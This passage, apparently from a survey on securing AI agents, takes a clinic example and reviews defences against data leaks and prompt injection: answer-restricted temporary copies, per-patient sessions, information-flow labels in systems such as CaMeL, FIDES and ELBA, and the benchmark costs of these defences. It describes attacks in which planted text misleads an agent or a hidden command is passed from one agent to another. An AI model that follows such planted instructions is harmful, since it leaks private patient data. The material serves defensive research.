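*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev et al., 2026) describes a similar method that uses temporary copies of the agent. The main agent first sets the form of the answer, which may be a number within a range or a choice from a list, but not free text. A copy then reads the restricted data and answers, and the software discards everything else the copy wrote. When the clinic revokes access at noon, the main agent's context contains the answer but not the row. The company that runs the model may still have logged both.

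This design made the agent more useful in their tests. An agent running GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of a set of simulated corporate tasks with the temporary copies and 56.5% without them, because without copies, reading restricted data barred the main agent from many later actions. Across both benchmarks and three models, the full system completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs.

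Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that even a fixed list of answers leaks a little information each time. If each answer is one of *m* options, then:

information revealed by *k* answers ≤ *k* × log₂ *m* bits

Ten yes-or-no answers can identify one diagnosis from a list of 1,000, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Sixteen can identify a date of birth in a given century. Totals can also reveal information about individuals. If the agent asks how many of Dr Lund's patients have diabetes, and then how many have it excluding Ben, the difference shows whether Ben has it.

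The clinic could therefore set a quota of answers for each patient and count them across all sessions and agents. But a quota does not help if the first question is "Does Ben have diabetes?", because the one-bit answer is the whole secret. Approving a short list of questions in advance would be safer, but the agent could not ask anything new. The answers may also be wrong. Text planted in the row could mislead the model that reads it, and a fixed form only guarantees that the wrong answer is one of the permitted ones.

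### Separate sessions and memories

One-row grants limit exposure less if the agent handles 60 patients in the same session, because all 60 rows accumulate in one context. The clinic can instead start a new session for each patient and keep each session's notes in a separate memory. After revoking access to Ben's row, it can delete Ben's session and memory without losing the work on Ada and Chloe. The short writing windows in Linera serve a similar purpose by reducing the number of sources behind each memory.

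The software has to enforce the separation, because Ding and colleagues warn that private memories can otherwise leak between users or sessions. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives the example of a main agent that starts one sub-agent per customer, each with access only to that customer's data. In the paper's system, ELBA, agents act by writing short programs in Haskell, a language whose compiler can check which operations a program may perform. As in AgentKernel, a sub-agent cannot have wider permissions than its parent. ELBA checks each program before running it and rejects any that break this rule.

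Agents that work over several days need a way to reuse earlier results. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) stores each result with its access restrictions and shows the planning model only a description, such as "invoice from Acme". The software retrieves the contents when it carries out the plan. In the paper's tests, agents retrieved the earlier result they needed in about 90% of cases with the restrictions enforced and 95% without.

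Separation prevents the agent from detecting anything that involves two patients, such as a shared address or a double booking. An ordinary calendar program can catch double bookings, but other connections would go unnoticed.

### Labels that follow the data

A hijacked agent can still send a stranger a row it read before its access was revoked, because the text remains in its context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes access control as a gate that only determines whether an agent may use a resource. Information-flow control also governs where the data goes afterwards. The software labels each piece of data and everything the agent makes from it, and checks the label before each tool call.

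In one common scheme, the label on a piece of data lists who may read it. As in MAP-Graph, only people who may read all the sources may read what the agent makes from them, and the agent may send a piece of data only to people on that data's list.

If the front desk and Dr Lund may read Ben's row, and the front desk and Dr Okafor may read Ada's, only the front desk may read a summary of both. The software blocks Ben's record from being sent to the stranger, whatever the model outputs. Because FIDES attaches labels when a tool reads the data, a label attached at eleven would not reflect a change of readers at noon. The clinic would need software that looks up the current readers before each message is sent.

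FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted, and blocks important actions that untrusted text may have influenced. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, prevents such text from influencing the plan at all. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. One model sees the user's request but none of the data, and writes a plan as a short program.
2. A separate program carries out the plan and calls the tools.
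3. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from emails and documents when the plan calls for it.
4. The program records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against the rules before every tool call.

Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. The clinic could use this check to reject a plan to email a patient's record outside the clinic, before anything decrypted the row.

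Such labels control direct copying but not everything someone can infer. If the agent books Ben into the diabetes clinic, anyone who sees the booking learns something about him, even if the agent copied no text from his record. Costa and colleagues consider a stricter rule impractical because it would forbid almost any visible action after the agent had read private data.

Agents also have to keep the labels when they pass work to each other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL. The main agent put text from a database into its instructions to a messaging agent, which trusted the whole message and followed a command hidden in the database text. Their fix was to send instructions and data separately. On their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it independently, and none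 with the fix.

### What the limits cost

An agent under all these limits might not be worth having at the clinic, and the evidence on labels partly supports this concern. The table shows how many AgentDojo tasks agents completed when not under attack, with the label rules off and on. The first row is an average over the four areas. The last two rows come from Zhou and colleagues, who used four 2026 models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.4.

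| System | Tasks | Rules off | Rules on |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, with GPT-4o | All four areas | 60.6% | 50.0% |
| SPA | AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| CaMeL | 21 Slack tasks | 62–81% | 19–29% |
| ELBA | 21 Slack tasks | 67–86% | 38–48% |

These results are less favourable to CaMeL than the summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which credits it with stopping nearly all attacks at comparable task performance. ELBA did better partly because its agents can read data before deciding what to do next, while a CaMeL plan is fixed from the start. The two systems also had different rules, so the gap does not measure the designs alone. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL.

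The security benefit is harder to see with recent models. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, all four models resisted every standard AgentDojo attack even with the rules off. The researchers then simulated a worst case by making sub-agents carry out the planted instructions. Up to 42% of these attacks succeeded without the rules and none with them, but the agents completed 33% to 44% fewer tasks.

Girrens and Wang attribute SPA's losses mainly to rules against acting on untrusted text. Rules that only prevent disclosure may cause smaller losses. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested a system that labels private records, such as a diagnosis, by owner and checks every attempt to write or share. Against requests disguised as collaborative work, it reduced the share of private items leaked from 52.2% to 0.5%. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared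 with 75.9% for the best prompt-based defence. However, the researchers did not test prompt injection, which a clinic cannot ignore if its agent reads email from the public.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that the usual comparison is unfair, because many real products ask a person to approve every important action. They told the model about the labels and rules so that it could plan around them. The model could also ask the user to vouch for a document once, rather than approve ten separate actions based on it. With o3-mini and no human approvals allowed, their agent completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that needed approval for every important action. For private data, they still preferred approval of each action, because whether it is right to share something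 depends so much on the situation.

Labels also become more restrictive as work goes on, a problem known as label creep. Once an agent has read one sensitive row, everything it writes may count as sensitive. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated label creep without language models. Dividing the work among more agents, or giving the sensitive tools to a few of them, reduced the spread of restrictions. But more agents also mean more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 connections and 20 have 190. No arrangement eliminated label creep, so the researchers conclude that agents also need safe ways to remove labels.

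AgentDojo does not test read quotas or one-row grants. The clinic could estimate their effect on its work from its own logs, by checking how many rows each of last month's tasks needed and how many tasks a given limit would have stopped.

### Replacing what has leaked

The clinic can make some leaked data useless without finding the copies, as with the passwords and access tokens exposed in the GitHub case. If the agent has read the code to the medicine store, the clinic can set a new one. It then has to give the new code to everyone who needs it and confirm that the old one no longer works. Changing the code does not undo anything anyone did with the old one. If the agent needs the new code for a tool, it should get a placeholder instead.

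Replacement does not help with Ben's diagnosis or with trade secrets. A company can change its manufacturing process, but a competitor who has learned the old one can still use it. Replacement partly helps with telephone numbers and bank accounts, since Ben could change them but would have to tell everyone who uses them. The clinic should therefore set its strictest limits on data that nobody can replace, even if a stolen password looks more urgent.

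The clinic can also give the agent replaceable substitutes for Ben's details, such as a forwarding number that the clinic can disconnect, or a random reference for each task instead of his name. The clinic would store the list that links references to patients where the agent cannot read it. If the agent's notes leaked, they would describe a patient with diabetes who needs an appointment before nine. In a small town, that might still be enough to identify him.
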